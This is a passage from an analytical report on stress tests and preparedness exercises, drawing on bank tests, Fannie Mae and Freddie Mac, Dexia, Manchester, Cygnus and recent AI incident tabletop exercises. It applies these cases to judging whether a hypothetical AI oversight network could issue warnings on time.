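Banking has the clearest examples of scenarios that were too mild. American regulators never included a pandemic in their bank tests, despite four alarming outbreaks between 2002 and 2012. In February 2020, when the coronavirus was already spreading in Wuhan, the Federal Reserve published a severe scenario in which unemployment peaked at 10%. By April, actual unemployment was above 14%. The severe scenario for 2022 kept short-term interest rates near zero, and a year later rising rates brought down Silicon Valley Bank. The bank had grown so fast that its first test was not due until 2024.

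Letting agencies choose whether to test themselves creates a double standard, because they can require tests of others. The Department of Health and Human Services makes local hospital groups practise for a surge of patients as a condition of federal funding, but no law makes the department test itself. The Federal Reserve also does not have to simulate the decisions it would make if several large banks failed. An agency that tests itself by choice can postpone the test, cut the awkward parts and send junior staff.

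Many tests also end without a verdict. Van Loo thinks agencies are no stricter with themselves than the Treasury secretary in a 2009 television sketch, who announces that he will grade banks on a "pass/pass" system. He wants Congress to require tests at regular intervals and an outside body, such as the Government Accountability Office, to help oversee them. Under his proposal, agencies would normally publish the results, including an estimate of the deaths and financial losses that poor preparation would cause.

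Van Loo admits that there is little direct evidence for these proposals. Severe crises are rare and differ from one another, so nobody can say what a better test would have changed. He also accepts that publicity might push agencies into preparing too much. It could also push them into choosing an easier test. Even a compulsory, fully public test run by an outside supervisor can fail badly, as the American test for two mortgage companies did.

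### Twenty-four passes before insolvency

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy or guarantee mortgages made by American lenders, and by mid-2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of them. In 1992 Congress created a supervisor for the two companies, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), and told it to write a stress test. Each quarter the companies would have to show that they had enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions. OFHEO took almost a decade to finish the test, which came into force in 2002. That year, in a paper published by Fannie Mae, Joseph Stiglitz and two other economists concluded that the risk of insolvency for a company that met the standard was "effectively zero".

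Both companies passed in all 24 quarters up to June 2008. On 6 September 2008 the government declared them insolvent and took control, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury. In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (2015), Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the main part of the test to find out what had gone wrong, focusing on 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about three-quarters of the companies' business.

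OFHEO used a statistical model to estimate how likely each kind of mortgage was to default, given its age, the size of the loan relative to the house price, and how house prices had changed since. It applied the model to the companies' current mortgages under a bad scenario, added up the losses over ten years, and worked out how much capital each company would need to absorb them.

The model was badly out of date. OFHEO had fitted it to mortgages issued between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it while the test was in force. In the older data, borrowers who took out loans for more than 90% of the price of their house were about four times as likely to default as those who borrowed less than 60%. In data from 2001 to 2008, they were 16 times as likely. During the crisis, defaults ran at four to five times the forecast, even when Frame and colleagues gave the model the true path of house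 prices.

The scenario was too mild as well. OFHEO based it on house prices in Texas and three neighbouring states, which fell 11% from peak to trough between 1984 and 1993. National prices fell 18% after 2006. The scenario also had prices rising 2% over the first ten quarters before they fell, although borrowers are most likely to default in the first few years of a loan.

Finally, OFHEO tested only the mortgages the companies already had. Congress's auditors had recommended this in 2002, because including future loans would have required guesswork. But more than half of the companies' mortgages that defaulted in 2008 dated from 2006 and 2007.

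Frame and colleagues calculated when different versions of the test would have shown that the minimum capital the companies had to hold against their guarantees, 0.45% of the loans, was too low.

| Version of the test | When losses would have exceeded the minimum |
|---|---|
| OFHEO's model and scenario | Third quarter of 2008 |
| Model re-estimated every quarter, OFHEO's scenario | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
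| OFHEO's model, actual fall in house prices | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| Re-estimated model with extra variables such as local unemployment, actual fall in house prices | By the end of 2006 |

Nobody in 2006 knew how far prices would fall, so the last two rows use information OFHEO didn't have. But OFHEO could have re-estimated the model with data available at the time, and that alone would have given nine months' warning.

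Frame and colleagues warn against condemning a stress test just because reality turned out worse than its scenario. A scenario harsh enough to rule out any failure would make companies hold so much capital that the cost might exceed the benefit. In their view, the mild scenario explains why the companies failed despite the test, but isn't in itself a fault. They do criticise the ten quarters of rising prices and the unrevised model, and OFHEO could have corrected both without foreseeing the crash.

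The test's openness helps explain why OFHEO did not change the model. The law required that anyone with the data be able to repeat the calculation, so OFHEO published every equation and parameter, and could change one only through a cumbersome rule-making process. Meanwhile, the companies could take risks they knew the model would miss. An oversight body can avoid this problem by publishing its method and past results but keeping the next scenario secret until the day of the test.

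Politics made changes harder still. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac spent $172 million on lobbying between 1998 and 2007, and OFHEO depended on Congress for its annual budget. After OFHEO investigated Fannie Mae's accounts, its initial budget for 2005 withheld the money until it had a new director. The investigation had been justified, since corrected accounts showed that Fannie Mae had fallen short of a separate legal minimum in 2002 and 2003 and had only just met the stress test's requirement in 2003.

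The 24 passes, like the example network's joint rounds, were far from independent, because OFHEO applied the same model and house-price path each time to a slowly changing portfolio.

### A safe bank in July, a rescue in October

The European bank test of 2011 lost its credibility much faster. The European Banking Authority (EBA), an EU agency founded that January, tested 91 banks. On 15 July it published results for 90, because one bank refused to allow publication. Eight banks fell short of the required capital, by €2.5 billion in total. Dexia, a French-Belgian bank, ranked 13th in the test, according to the European Court of Auditors' *European banking supervision taking shape* (2014). On 10 October Belgium, France and Luxembourg agreed to restructure Dexia and guarantee up to €90 billion of its financing.

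Dexia relied heavily on short-term borrowing and held a lot of southern European government debt. The EBA had tested whether banks had enough capital, but not whether they could keep paying their bills if lenders withdrew. The test was also lenient on government debt. According to the EBA's *2011 EU-Wide Stress Test Aggregate Report* (2011), the scenario reduced the value of government bonds that banks held for trading and required larger provisions against losses. But no government defaulted in it, and critics complained about this in City A.M.'s *Regulator admits bank stress tests failed on sovereign debt*. The EBA's chairman, Andrea Enria, admitted that the test had not reassured markets, mainly because of how it treated this debt.

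The European Commission defended the test by pointing out that the market for government debt had worsened since July, according to Agence Europe's *Commission defends stress tests amidst concerns about Dexia* (2011). This is a poor defence, because a stress test is meant to find out what happens when conditions get worse, and a pass that holds only while markets stay calm is of little use to the bank's lenders.

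The EBA had little control over its own test. The European Central Bank designed the adverse scenario, the banks calculated their own results, and national supervisors checked them first. The EBA then had 15 people, ten of them on loan from national authorities, to review the figures from all 91 banks.

### Why the American test of 2009 was believed

In February 2009, at the worst point of the financial crisis, the US Treasury announced a stress test of the 19 largest American banking groups. In May supervisors reported that ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital. Investors largely believed the results and became less uncertain about the banks.

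Frame and colleagues attribute much of the 2009 bank stress test's credibility to the public money behind it. If a bank fell short and couldn't raise the capital from investors, the Treasury would provide it. The harshness of the scenario doesn't explain why people believed the results, since it assumed average unemployment of 8.9% in 2009 and the true figure was 9.3%.

Public money matters because it makes it safer for supervisors to announce that a bank has failed. Suppose they find that a large bank is $20 billion short and nobody can fill the gap. If they publish the result, the bank's lenders may flee and destroy it within days. The supervisors have a strong reason to find the bank sound, so investors who understand this will not trust a pass. If the money is ready, a bank that fails the test gets the capital it needs instead of facing a run, so supervisors can be honest and investors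 know it. Only one of the ten, the car-finance company GMAC, needed new money from the Treasury.

The EU had no common fund for weak banks in 2011, so banks that failed a stress test would have had to turn to their own governments, some of which were struggling to borrow. In 2012 the euro area countries promised Spain up to €100 billion to repair its banks. A new test then found that 14 Spanish banking groups could need close to €60 billion. A year earlier, the EBA had found a need for only €2.5 billion across all 90 banks it tested. The promised money made a large figure much safer to publish, though part of the difference may also reflect the deterioration of Spain's economy between the two tests.

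A ministry that tests its AI regulator with no budget to fix what it finds has good reason to report a pass, because a failure would only embarrass it. A pass would be more believable if the ministry set aside money for extra staff before the test.

### A surge test for the example network

The example network can start with simple arithmetic. Suppose 60% of its 40 staff are tied to routine work such as joint rounds, and each incident needs a team of eight. Then:

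free staff: 40 × (1 − 0.60) = 16  
incidents it can handle at once: 16 ÷ 8 = 2

Three incidents at once would need 24 people, so the network would miss a deadline in its pass standard for at least one incident.

How long each team stays busy matters as much as its size. Suppose six incidents a year arrive at random times. If a team can disband on Day 13, once the network has published its warning, three or more incidents will overlap only about 0.14% of the time, or half a day a year. If all eight people have to stay until Day 90 to defend the warning, three or more will overlap about 19% of the time. Incidents may also cluster. One flaw in a popular model could let agents break into several companies in the same week, so the network could face three incidents at once even in an otherwise quiet year.

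The calculation also needs to include work the network has agreed to but not yet started. OFHEO left out future loans, and the network could make the same mistake with future joint rounds. If new commitments raised the routine share from 60% to 70%, only 12 people would be free, enough for only one incident.

### Working back from failure

A reverse stress test starts from failure and works back to the smallest load that would cause it. The ECB used a similar method on euro area banks in 2026. It told each bank to assume that its main capital ratio had fallen by three percentage points and to invent a geopolitical crisis that would cause the fall. The ECB reported that most banks explained convincingly how their scenario would lead to losses.

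Requiring every scenario to do the same damage prevents a bank from passing by choosing a mild one. The bank could still choose a crisis so far-fetched that nobody would expect it to prepare for it. Looking for the smallest shock that would do that damage makes this harder, because someone else can propose a smaller or more likely one.

For the example network, failure means having no signed warning by Day 12. When it is handling two incidents, all 16 free staff are busy, so one person falling ill would be enough to make it fail. The other loads to test are those a hard case would bring. Suppose a developer refuses to give access, so the team needs four more people to reconstruct events from the victim's logs. The developer also asks a court to block the warning, which occupies another four people, and a sponsor that objects recalls the staff it has lent. Routine work still takes 24 people.

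| Load | People needed | People free | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two incidents | 16 | 16 | Copes |
| Three incidents | 24 | 16 | Breaks |
| Two incidents, one person ill | 16 | 15 | Breaks |
| One incident, access refused | 12 | 16 | Copes |
| One incident, access refused, court challenge | 16 | 16 | Copes |
| One incident, access refused, court challenge, one sponsor recalls three people | 16 | 13 | Breaks |
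| One incident, sponsors recall all nine borrowed evaluators | 8 | 7 | Breaks |

The network could truthfully report that it copes with two incidents at once, even though it would fail in a single hard case. This may be easy to fix. If one sponsor recalls three people, the network only has to move three others off routine work. It needs a rule that lets someone postpone a joint round at a day's notice, and its members need to have agreed to this beforehand.

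The figure of eight people per incident is a guess. If a team needs nine, the network can handle only one incident. Time records from past evaluations would give a better estimate. The network could also check whether 16 people are available by requesting them on an ordinary working day and counting how many are free by the next morning. It should count evaluators separately. If it has 15 evaluators, nine are busy with routine work, and each team needs four, the remaining six can staff only one team.

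Extra staff won't help with every load, so the network also has to test some of them by other means:

- **Court challenge.** The network could give its lawyers a draft application to block a warning and see whether they can answer it in two days. A judge who grants the order stops the warning however many people are working on it.
- **Refused access.** A team could take an old incident and try to reach an assessment within ten days without the developer's logs. If it can't, the network needs another source of evidence.
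- **A sponsor's objection.** The network should check who may sign a warning if the chair comes from the country that objects. If the rules require unanimity, one sponsor can break the network without recalling anyone.

### Reading a reported pass

Outsiders often learn little more than that an organisation has passed. *EU-wide stress tests for banks* (European Court of Auditors, 2019) reports that, for the 2018 EU test, the European Banking Authority published an unprecedented amount of information about individual banks, but not how many of them would have breached their capital requirements. The shocks were often milder in countries with weaker economies, and national authorities had helped to shape the scenario.

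| Question | Reason for asking |
|---|---|
| Who chose the scenario? | People who would suffer from a failure may choose a mild one, or spare the weakest. |
| What is the shock measured against? | The EBA's 2011 scenario put output four percentage points below forecast. If the forecast was 3% growth, that is a fall of only 1%. |
| When did anyone last revise the model? | OFHEO was still using estimates from mortgages issued before 1998 when the companies failed in 2008. |
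| Who supplied the figures, and who checked them? | The Spanish bank Bankia passed in 2011, then changed its reported profit for that year from €309 million to a loss of €4.3 billion. |
| What did the test leave out? | The EBA left out a loss of funding, and OFHEO left out future loans. |
| What happens to an organisation that fails? | If nobody can pay for the repair, the testers have a reason to avoid finding a failure. |
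| Has anyone ever failed? | If weak organisations always pass, a pass teaches nothing. |

A test that fails only a few weak bodies is hardly better than one that fails none. If 98% of strong bodies and 95% of weak ones pass, a pass raises the probability that a body is strong from 50% to only 51%.

A few failures don't prove that a test is good. Eight banks failed the 2011 European stress test, but Dexia passed and needed a bailout months later. The judge can check a new test by applying it to a regulator that later failed, using only documents from before its crisis. If Japan's nuclear regulator would have passed in 2010, the test needs to be harder before anyone relies on it for an AI regulator.

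## Tabletop and live exercises

Staffing figures can show that the example network has 16 people free for an emergency, but not whether its chair would sign a warning over a member government's objection. An exercise can provide some evidence about this because it puts officials in an invented crisis where others can watch what they do. In the mildest exercises, officials only say what they would do, and most can guess which answer the organisers want.

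### From discussion to unannounced drill

*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) divides exercises into those in which people talk and those in which they act. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through their decisions in an invented crisis, usually without time pressure, so an afternoon can cover several weeks of events. In a live exercise, staff carry out their tasks in real time. The table shows how the example network could use each kind.

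| Exercise | What the network's staff would do | What it could reveal | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Talk through the 12 days before a warning in one afternoon | Unclear duties, missing powers, disagreement about when to act | Whether people would do what they say |
| Drill of one task | Assess an intrusion from the victim's logs alone | Whether they have the skills and tools, and how long it takes | Delays between one team and the next |
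| Command-post exercise | Make the decisions from their own offices, sending real messages | Lost messages, an overloaded coordinator | Technical work, if the organisers supply the results |
| Full-scale exercise | Do everything from the first alarm to a warning ready to publish | Whether the steps work together | How staff behave when they don't expect a test |
| Unannounced drill | Respond to an alarm on an ordinary day, believing it to be real | Who is missing, and what people do by habit | The later weeks, because the organisers must soon tell them the truth |

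Tabletop exercises are cheap, and they suit new plans because people who have never met can find out what they expect of one another. But live exercises have exposed errors that neither discussion nor ordinary work had revealed. NHS England requires hospitals to hold a communications test every six months, a tabletop exercise every year, and a major live exercise and a command-post exercise every three years.

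Unannounced drills are the best way to observe habits. From December 2015 to May 2016, New York City's health department sent actors feigning symptoms of measles or MERS, a dangerous respiratory disease, to 49 hospital emergency departments. Staff masked and isolated the patient in 78% of the 95 visits, but cleaned their hands properly in only 36%. A tabletop exercise would not have revealed this lapse, because nearly every nurse would have remembered to mention hand cleaning.

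The example network could do something similar by sending its duty officer, on a Saturday night, an invented report of an intrusion. A false alarm about an AI agent could reach a newspaper or a developer's shareholders, so someone outside the team would have to know it was a drill and be ready to stop it.

### Designing an exercise that a weak body would fail

Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014), in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises*, drew on more than 70 public health exercises that they had designed and evaluated, and on a panel of 61 practitioners. The panel agreed that when senior people stay away, the others make different decisions or make them at the wrong level. This matters a great deal for the example network, where the main doubt is whether the chair will sign. If a deputy plays the chair and signs, the scorers should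 record the decision step as untested, because they still don't know whether the chair would sign.

The exercise also needs someone who tries to make the network fail. Organisers often represent a difficult company with a few prewritten messages, but a person can adapt. A retired company lawyer could play the developer, with instructions to delay the warning past Day 12 by any lawful means. The lawyer might offer a meeting on Day 11 or release half the logs on a Friday evening. Another player could represent the objecting member government and telephone the chair directly.

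Hidden information makes it harder to guess the right answer. The network's team should see the victim's logs, but only the developer's player and the organisers should know what the agent did. A coin toss can decide whether the team gets the dangerous or the harmless scenario from the pass standard. Otherwise, officials who know they are in a crisis exercise will conclude there is a crisis. A network that chose at random between issuing a warning and closing the case would have a one in four chance of getting two such exercises right, and a one in 16 chance of getting four right.

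A tabletop exercise that occupies 16 people for half a day takes eight working days of staff time, while a team of eight that works through the full 12 days in real time would need at least 64. But compressing the schedule removes many of the delays that would make the network miss its deadline, such as a legal review that takes three days or a member who is travelling. A compromise is to run only the slowest step in real time, for example by sending the draft warning to every member on a Friday afternoon and recording when the last one answers.

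The panel that Savoia and colleagues consulted also wanted measurable objectives from the start, and enough trained outside evaluators to work out why something failed. The pass standard supplies the objectives, because evaluators can check whether there is a signed warning on Day 12, however good the discussion was. Savoia and colleagues recommend combining this kind of checklist with ratings and written comments, because a checklist doesn't explain a failure.

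Evaluators usually watch individuals but draw conclusions about the organisation. Its success in an exercise might depend on one excellent analyst, who could be on holiday during the real event. Organisers can check for this by sending that person home on the second morning.

Van Loo's complaint that agencies choose mild tests applies here too, and passing a mild exercise is weak evidence. Suppose, using invented figures, that 95% of strong networks and 85% of weak ones would pass a friendly tabletop exercise. A pass would raise the probability that the example network is strong from 50% to only 53%. If 75% of strong networks and 30% of weak ones would pass the harder version, a pass would raise it to 71% and a fail would lower it to 26%. Some weak networks would pass even the harder version because it leaves out the real consequences of a confrontation. The chair knows that the warning won't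 be published, so no developer will withdraw a model over it.

### The AI exercises so far

In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on an AI security incident. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft building in Virginia and discussed an attack involving an AI-enabled system. Scale AI, which supplies training data and evaluations, hosted a second exercise in San Francisco. By its count, more than 90 experts attended.

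According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises mainly aimed to improve how companies and governments share information and to find weaknesses in their response plans. CISA used them to write a playbook for cooperation and followed good practice by testing a draft before publication, in the second exercise, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. But the exercises involved cooperation among people who had chosen to attend, so they are weak evidence about what would happen if a company refused to share its logs.

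The European exercises were closer to a hard case. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three that RAND Europe, a research institute, developed with the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a Canadian AI institute. In Germany, the Netherlands and France, 15 to 20 senior officials played members of a cabinet. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, an invented model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly supported and funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a mistake and harming a national asset.

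In the second half, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards and published its weights. The government could no longer reduce the danger by pressuring one company.

The officials struggled to decide when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis, which took time they could have used to respond. They had no trustworthy way to assess the model themselves, so they had to rely on the developer's account of its risks. They also debated whether to share intelligence only with close allies or more widely, possibly even with adversaries. International negotiations were too slow to help during the crisis. Afterwards, the participants wanted agreed thresholds for escalation, their own technical evaluators, a review of how exposed critical systems were, and rules about what developers must tell the government.

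These findings about gaps are useful, and other evidence can confirm some of them. For example, a ministry can check whether it employs anyone who could evaluate FlowGPT. The findings are also somewhat more credible because the same issues dominated in three countries, although the script encouraged this. The organisers had made the government a sponsor of the developer, so every group was bound to discuss the conflict of interest.

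The exercises can't show how an existing oversight body would act. The officials played ministers instead of doing their own jobs, and a cabinet has different powers, information and concerns from a regulator. An official who would never defy a minister at work can easily do so while playing one. The exercises also had no standard for passing or failing, such as agreeing on a threshold or barring FlowGPT quickly, because the organisers wanted to help officials think about the risks.

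Other recent exercises mostly have the same strengths and limits. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten sessions in which 119 officials, analysts and specialists faced a pandemic after the accidental release of an AI-designed virus. The sessions belong to a series in which, according to RAND, participants imitate a meeting of the most senior members of the US National Security Council. CIGI, a Canadian research centre, based *AI National Security Scenarios* on a full-day exercise it held with the Canadian government in spring 2025.

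*Responding to the Unknown*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, describes a simulation that made more use of hidden information. Participants received ambiguous intelligence about a laboratory that might have lost control of a system, and had to respond before they could be sure. *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a July 2026 exercise in which members of the US House of Representatives practised responding to Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure during a crisis over Taiwan. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI company executives were also planning for the aftermath of a disaster.

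In most of these exercises, participants consider what a government should do about AI. An oversight body would have to play itself, with its actual powers and staff, against someone trying to stop it to find out whether it would meet its own deadlines.

### Two exercises before the Manchester bombing

Researchers seldom get to compare an exercise with a real emergency. *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises* (Chambers, Khan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 15 studies of how to improve such exercises. Ten of the studies evaluated a single exercise, mostly from participants' feedback and the organisers' reflections. The reviewers call the effect of exercises on real emergencies an underdeveloped area of research.

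On 22 March 2017, 108 health managers and commanders in Manchester took part in Exercise Elsa, a one-day tabletop exercise with about 400 imaginary casualties. They tried out a new plan that assigned a fixed number of patients to each hospital in advance. A week later, Exercise Socrates tested the plan in real time, with 187 casualties from a simulated bomb and gun attack at Manchester airport. On 22 May, a suicide bomber attacked the Manchester Arena, killing 22 people and injuring many more, 116 of whom needed hospital treatment.

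Skryabina and colleagues surveyed health staff who had responded to that bombing or to two attacks in London. They received 86 replies, 79 of them about Manchester, and interviewed 21 people. The 36 respondents who had taken part in an exercise rated their own training higher on average than the others did (3.61 versus 3.06), a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

But this was the only clear difference among 18 comparisons of how the two groups saw the response. They gave almost the same ratings to their own performance (4.06 and 3.94) and to their organisation's command and coordination (4.33 and 4.30). Exercises may make people feel prepared without making them perform better. The benefit may also have spread to people who missed the exercises, since some interviewees said these colleagues followed the lead of those who had attended. That would raise both groups' ratings. The survey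 can't distinguish between these explanations.

Trainers often divide evidence about training into four levels: whether people liked it, what they learned, whether they behaved differently afterwards, and whether results improved. The ratings belong mostly to the first two levels. Staff gave them three to seven months after the bombing, and people who had enjoyed the exercises or were proud of their response may have been more likely to reply. Several of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which had helped run the exercises. The researchers called the findings "strong objective evidence", but a survey of this kind can't support that description. Hospital records, such as how long patients waited for a scan or an operation, would have been much stronger evidence.

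The interviews are better evidence about behaviour, because people described particular decisions. One participant had learned in the exercise to keep operating theatre space for head injuries, and did so on the night. Staff had also fixed problems with the blood supply. Ambulance controllers didn't have to call each hospital to ask how many patients it could take, because the hospitals already knew their numbers. The plan was still a draft, and one interviewee believed nobody would have used it without the results of Socrates.

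The live exercise, Socrates, also seemed more useful than the tabletop, Elsa. When asked directly, 24 of 28 Socrates participants said it had improved their response, compared with 5 of 13 for Elsa. Excluding the eight people who attended both, the figures were 19 of 20 and 2 of 5. These numbers are very small, and Elsa was mainly for commanders, while Socrates also involved staff who would treat patients.

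The public inquiry into the bombing, chaired by Sir John Saunders, described a much worse emergency response at the Arena itself. In November 2022 he reported that the fire service took more than two hours to arrive. Only three paramedics went into the room where the bomb had exploded while injured people were still there. The police officer in charge of the early response declared a possible armed attack but didn't tell the other emergency services. Saunders concluded that one of the victims, John Atkinson, would probably have survived if the response had been better.

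A large live exercise at a Manchester shopping centre in May 2016 had already shown that the duty officer could become overloaded and leave the fire and ambulance services without information. The police had not solved the problem a year later.

The survey and the inquiry mostly describe different people. Of the 86 people who answered the survey, 64 worked for hospital trusts and only five for an ambulance service, and it did not cover police officers or firefighters. So the exercises may well have helped the hospitals a great deal while the services at the scene failed to work together. The survey alone would have given the impression that exercises had prepared Manchester well, while the inquiry alone might have made them seem useless.

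### Findings that nobody acted on

Two American exercises came even closer to predicting a disaster. In July 2004 about 300 officials met in Louisiana to plan for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans and killed more than 60,000 people. The planners knew that roughly 100,000 residents had no car. According to Senate investigators, a follow-up meeting that autumn fell through because federal officials couldn't find about $15,000 for travel. When Hurricane Katrina flooded the city in August 2005, there was still no finished plan for moving people without cars. The exercise did help rescue and medical teams, which used plans its participants had drafted.

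In Crimson Contagion, which ended in August 2019, federal departments, 12 states and many hospitals practised for a simulated flu pandemic that began in China and killed 586,000 Americans. A draft report that October described confusion about which department was in charge and a shortage of protective equipment. Both problems returned when COVID-19 reached the United States in January 2020. This is weaker evidence of neglect than Katrina, because no government could have rebuilt its supply of masks in three months.

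In October 2016, over three years before COVID-19 reached Britain, more than 950 people took part in Exercise Cygnus, which simulated the seventh week of a flu pandemic that would infect up to half the population. Baroness Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into COVID-19, recounts in *Module 1 report* (Hallett, 2024) that the exercise produced 22 detailed lessons and found that Britain's plans and capacity were "currently not sufficient" for a severe pandemic. Ministers discussed Cygnus in February 2017, but the record of their meeting doesn't mention that finding.

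The government did set up a board to fix the problems. An official warned in 2017 that the health department was not committing enough staff, but Matt Hancock, who became health secretary in 2018, told the inquiry that he had found the board reassuring because there was a structure with resources. The board didn't meet for a year from November 2018, while the government prepared for leaving the EU without a deal. Hallett found that the work would have been late in any case. One minister argued that those preparations had made the country "match fit" for the pandemic, because the government had recruited about 15,000 people it could redeploy.

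By June 2020, several months into the real pandemic, the government counted eight of the 22 lessons as complete, six as partly addressed and eight as still in progress, according to its progress table, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) later published. A lesson could be marked complete before the work was finished. Officials gave that label to the lesson about finding extra capacity in hospitals and social care during a severe pandemic because the health service had written two internal briefing papers, although the detailed guidance for staff was still unfinished. Hallett counted the same planning among the work that remained incomplete in January 2020.

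Exercise Alice, in February 2016, had been more relevant to COVID-19 because it simulated an outbreak of MERS, another coronavirus disease. Participants agreed on 12 actions, including a briefing paper on South Korea's handling of its 2015 outbreak and a comparison of quarantine with voluntary isolation. The health department never assigned the actions to anyone, and nobody completed either of those two.

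Hallett found that exercises between 2003 and 2016 repeatedly exposed the same critical gaps in areas including testing, contact tracing, isolation, border controls and extra capacity in hospitals and care homes. Several had appeared in Exercise Shipshape in June 2003. She attributes the lack of action to competing priorities, bureaucracy and frequent staff changes. Officials had become more concerned with holding exercises and writing reports than with carrying out the recommendations.

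Secrecy made this easier. The Local Government Association, which represents English councils, obtained the Cygnus report only after another organisation went to court in 2020, and didn't learn that Exercise Alice had taken place until 2022. Its chief executive said that councils would have planned differently if they had known about the discussion of quarantine. In the United States, Savoia and colleagues found that many agencies don't publish exercise data because they fear criticism.

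### What Britain has changed

Hallett recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. She said that after any civil emergency exercise, governments should publish a report within three months and, within six months, a plan stating who will do what. She also wanted a shared archive, so that new officials could read what their predecessors had learned.

The government accepted much of this. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK Government UK COVID-19 Inquiry Response* (2025), it plans a large national exercise every year from 2026 to 2030 and will publish the findings unless there is a good reason not to, such as national security. But it allows itself up to 12 months to report, four times as long as Hallett recommended. In July 2025 officials were still working out how to build the archive.

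Exercise Pegasus, held in autumn 2025, corrected two faults in Cygnus. Cygnus had assumed a flu virus and began in the seventh week of the outbreak, so nobody could practise stopping it. According to UK Parliament records, Pegasus began as an unfamiliar virus emerged from an invented island and participants tried to contain it. A minister told the House of Lords in January 2026 that thousands of people had taken part and that a further phase, on recovery, would follow in the summer (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

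The UK government published its *Pandemic preparedness strategy* in March 2026, using early findings from Pegasus rather than waiting for the full report. It replaced a 2011 flu strategy that the government itself called outdated. The government promised the full report for winter 2026, more than a year after the first three phases ended. That report would be especially useful if it went through the 22 lessons from Cygnus and stated which problems Pegasus had shown to be fixed. Otherwise readers won't be able to tell how many of the problems it lists were already known from Cygnus.

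### Counting repairs

An outsider judging an oversight body by its exercises should therefore ask for its repair rate, the share of findings that it has fixed and that have passed a retest. Suppose outside scorers find 20 faults in the example network's exercise. A year later, the network has marked 12 as fixed. The scorers retest ten of these and find that seven no longer occur.

share marked complete: 12 ÷ 20 = 60%  
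repair rate: 7 ÷ 20 = 35%

The score from the original exercise is less useful by itself because it goes out of date. Britain in effect failed Cygnus, and that result was correct. But if the government had spent the next three years fixing the problems the exercise found, the result would have been badly misleading by 2020. The repair rate helps show whether an old result still holds.

It is also harder for a network to repair its faults than for its chair to be brave for one afternoon, because a repair may mean moving staff away from joint rounds, asking a ministry for money or making a member government give up a veto. Suppose 60% of strong networks but only 15% of weak ones would repair at least half their faults within a year. A network's probability of being strong would then rise from 50% to 80% if it made those repairs, and fall to 32% if it didn't.

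The exercises that came shortly before a real emergency give a rough check on the idea.

| Exercise | A problem it raised | Action before the emergency | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Socrates (2017) | Weaknesses in the supply of blood | Staff fixed them within two months | Staff said the changes helped |
| Manchester police exercise (2016) | Overloaded duty officer | Not solved after a year | The other services lacked information |
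| Hurricane Pam (2004) | Residents without cars | No finished plan after 13 months | Many could not leave |
| Crimson Contagion (2019) | Confusion about who was in charge | Little time to act | The confusion returned |
| Alice (2016) | No plan for quarantine | Nobody assigned the task | No system of mass isolation in 2020 |
| Cygnus (2016) | Too little spare capacity in social care | Some planning, but no solution | The problem remained in 2020 |
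| South Korean tabletop (2019) | How to identify an unknown coronavirus | Experts worked on a testing method | Rapid testing in early 2020 |

South Korea held a tabletop exercise on 17 December 2019 about a family returning from China with unexplained pneumonia, Reuters later reported. It was only a discussion, but a tabletop exercise can be very useful if people act on it. The laboratories and isolation rooms South Korea built after its 2015 MERS outbreak probably mattered more than the two weeks of extra preparation from the exercise.

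Manchester is the most informative comparison, because both exercises preceded the same attack. The hospitals and the police each learned of a weakness beforehand, and the hospitals had far less time to fix theirs. But the hospitals' task was easier, since they received patients some distance away while the police had to decide whether a gunman was still in the building. Japan's nuclear regulator is a similar case, because Japan had not carried out an important 2007 recommendation when the Fukushima accident happened.

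These cases are stronger evidence for fixing faults than for testing whether the fixes work. There is no sign that Manchester's hospitals tested the new blood arrangements in another exercise before the bombing. The argument for a second test comes mainly from Cygnus, where officials could call a lesson complete after writing a paper that few people had seen. The cases are also not a fair sample, because the exercises are famous partly for the disasters that followed.

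A high repair rate also doesn't show what an exercise left out. When COVID-19 arrived, Scotland had completed 14 of the 22 Cygnus lessons, compared with the eight that the British government counted in June 2020. But Scotland had no system for mass testing and contact tracing either, because no British exercise had tested one. If the example network's exercise ended on Day 13, the network could repair every fault the scorers found and still withdraw its warning on Day 40 when a developer stopped cooperating. The scorers should report the repair rate together with the steps of the pass standard that the exercise covered.

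An organisation could also manipulate the rate by asking the scorers to record 30 trivial faults, such as an outdated telephone list, and fixing them all in a week. The scorers should therefore write the list of faults themselves, rank the faults before anyone starts to fix them, and report the most serious ones separately. The second test should use a different scenario, because a network that has rehearsed one intrusion several times may have learned to handle only that intrusion.

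Publishing repair rates instead of scores could reduce the fear of criticism that Savoia and colleagues describe, because a body judged by its repairs can admit to 20 faults without embarrassment as long as it fixes them. A body that publishes only its score has a reason to make its exercises easy.

Some of the problems an exercise finds can only be fixed by people other than the institution's staff. The example network can rewrite its duty roster in a day, but only its members can change the rule that lets one of them block a warning, and only their treasuries can pay for more evaluators. The list of findings should name who has to act on each one and by what date. If the network has fixed everything within its control but three requests have been waiting in a ministry for a year, its staff are probably competent, but its sponsors may not support it in a hard case.

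## Forecasting how the institution will perform

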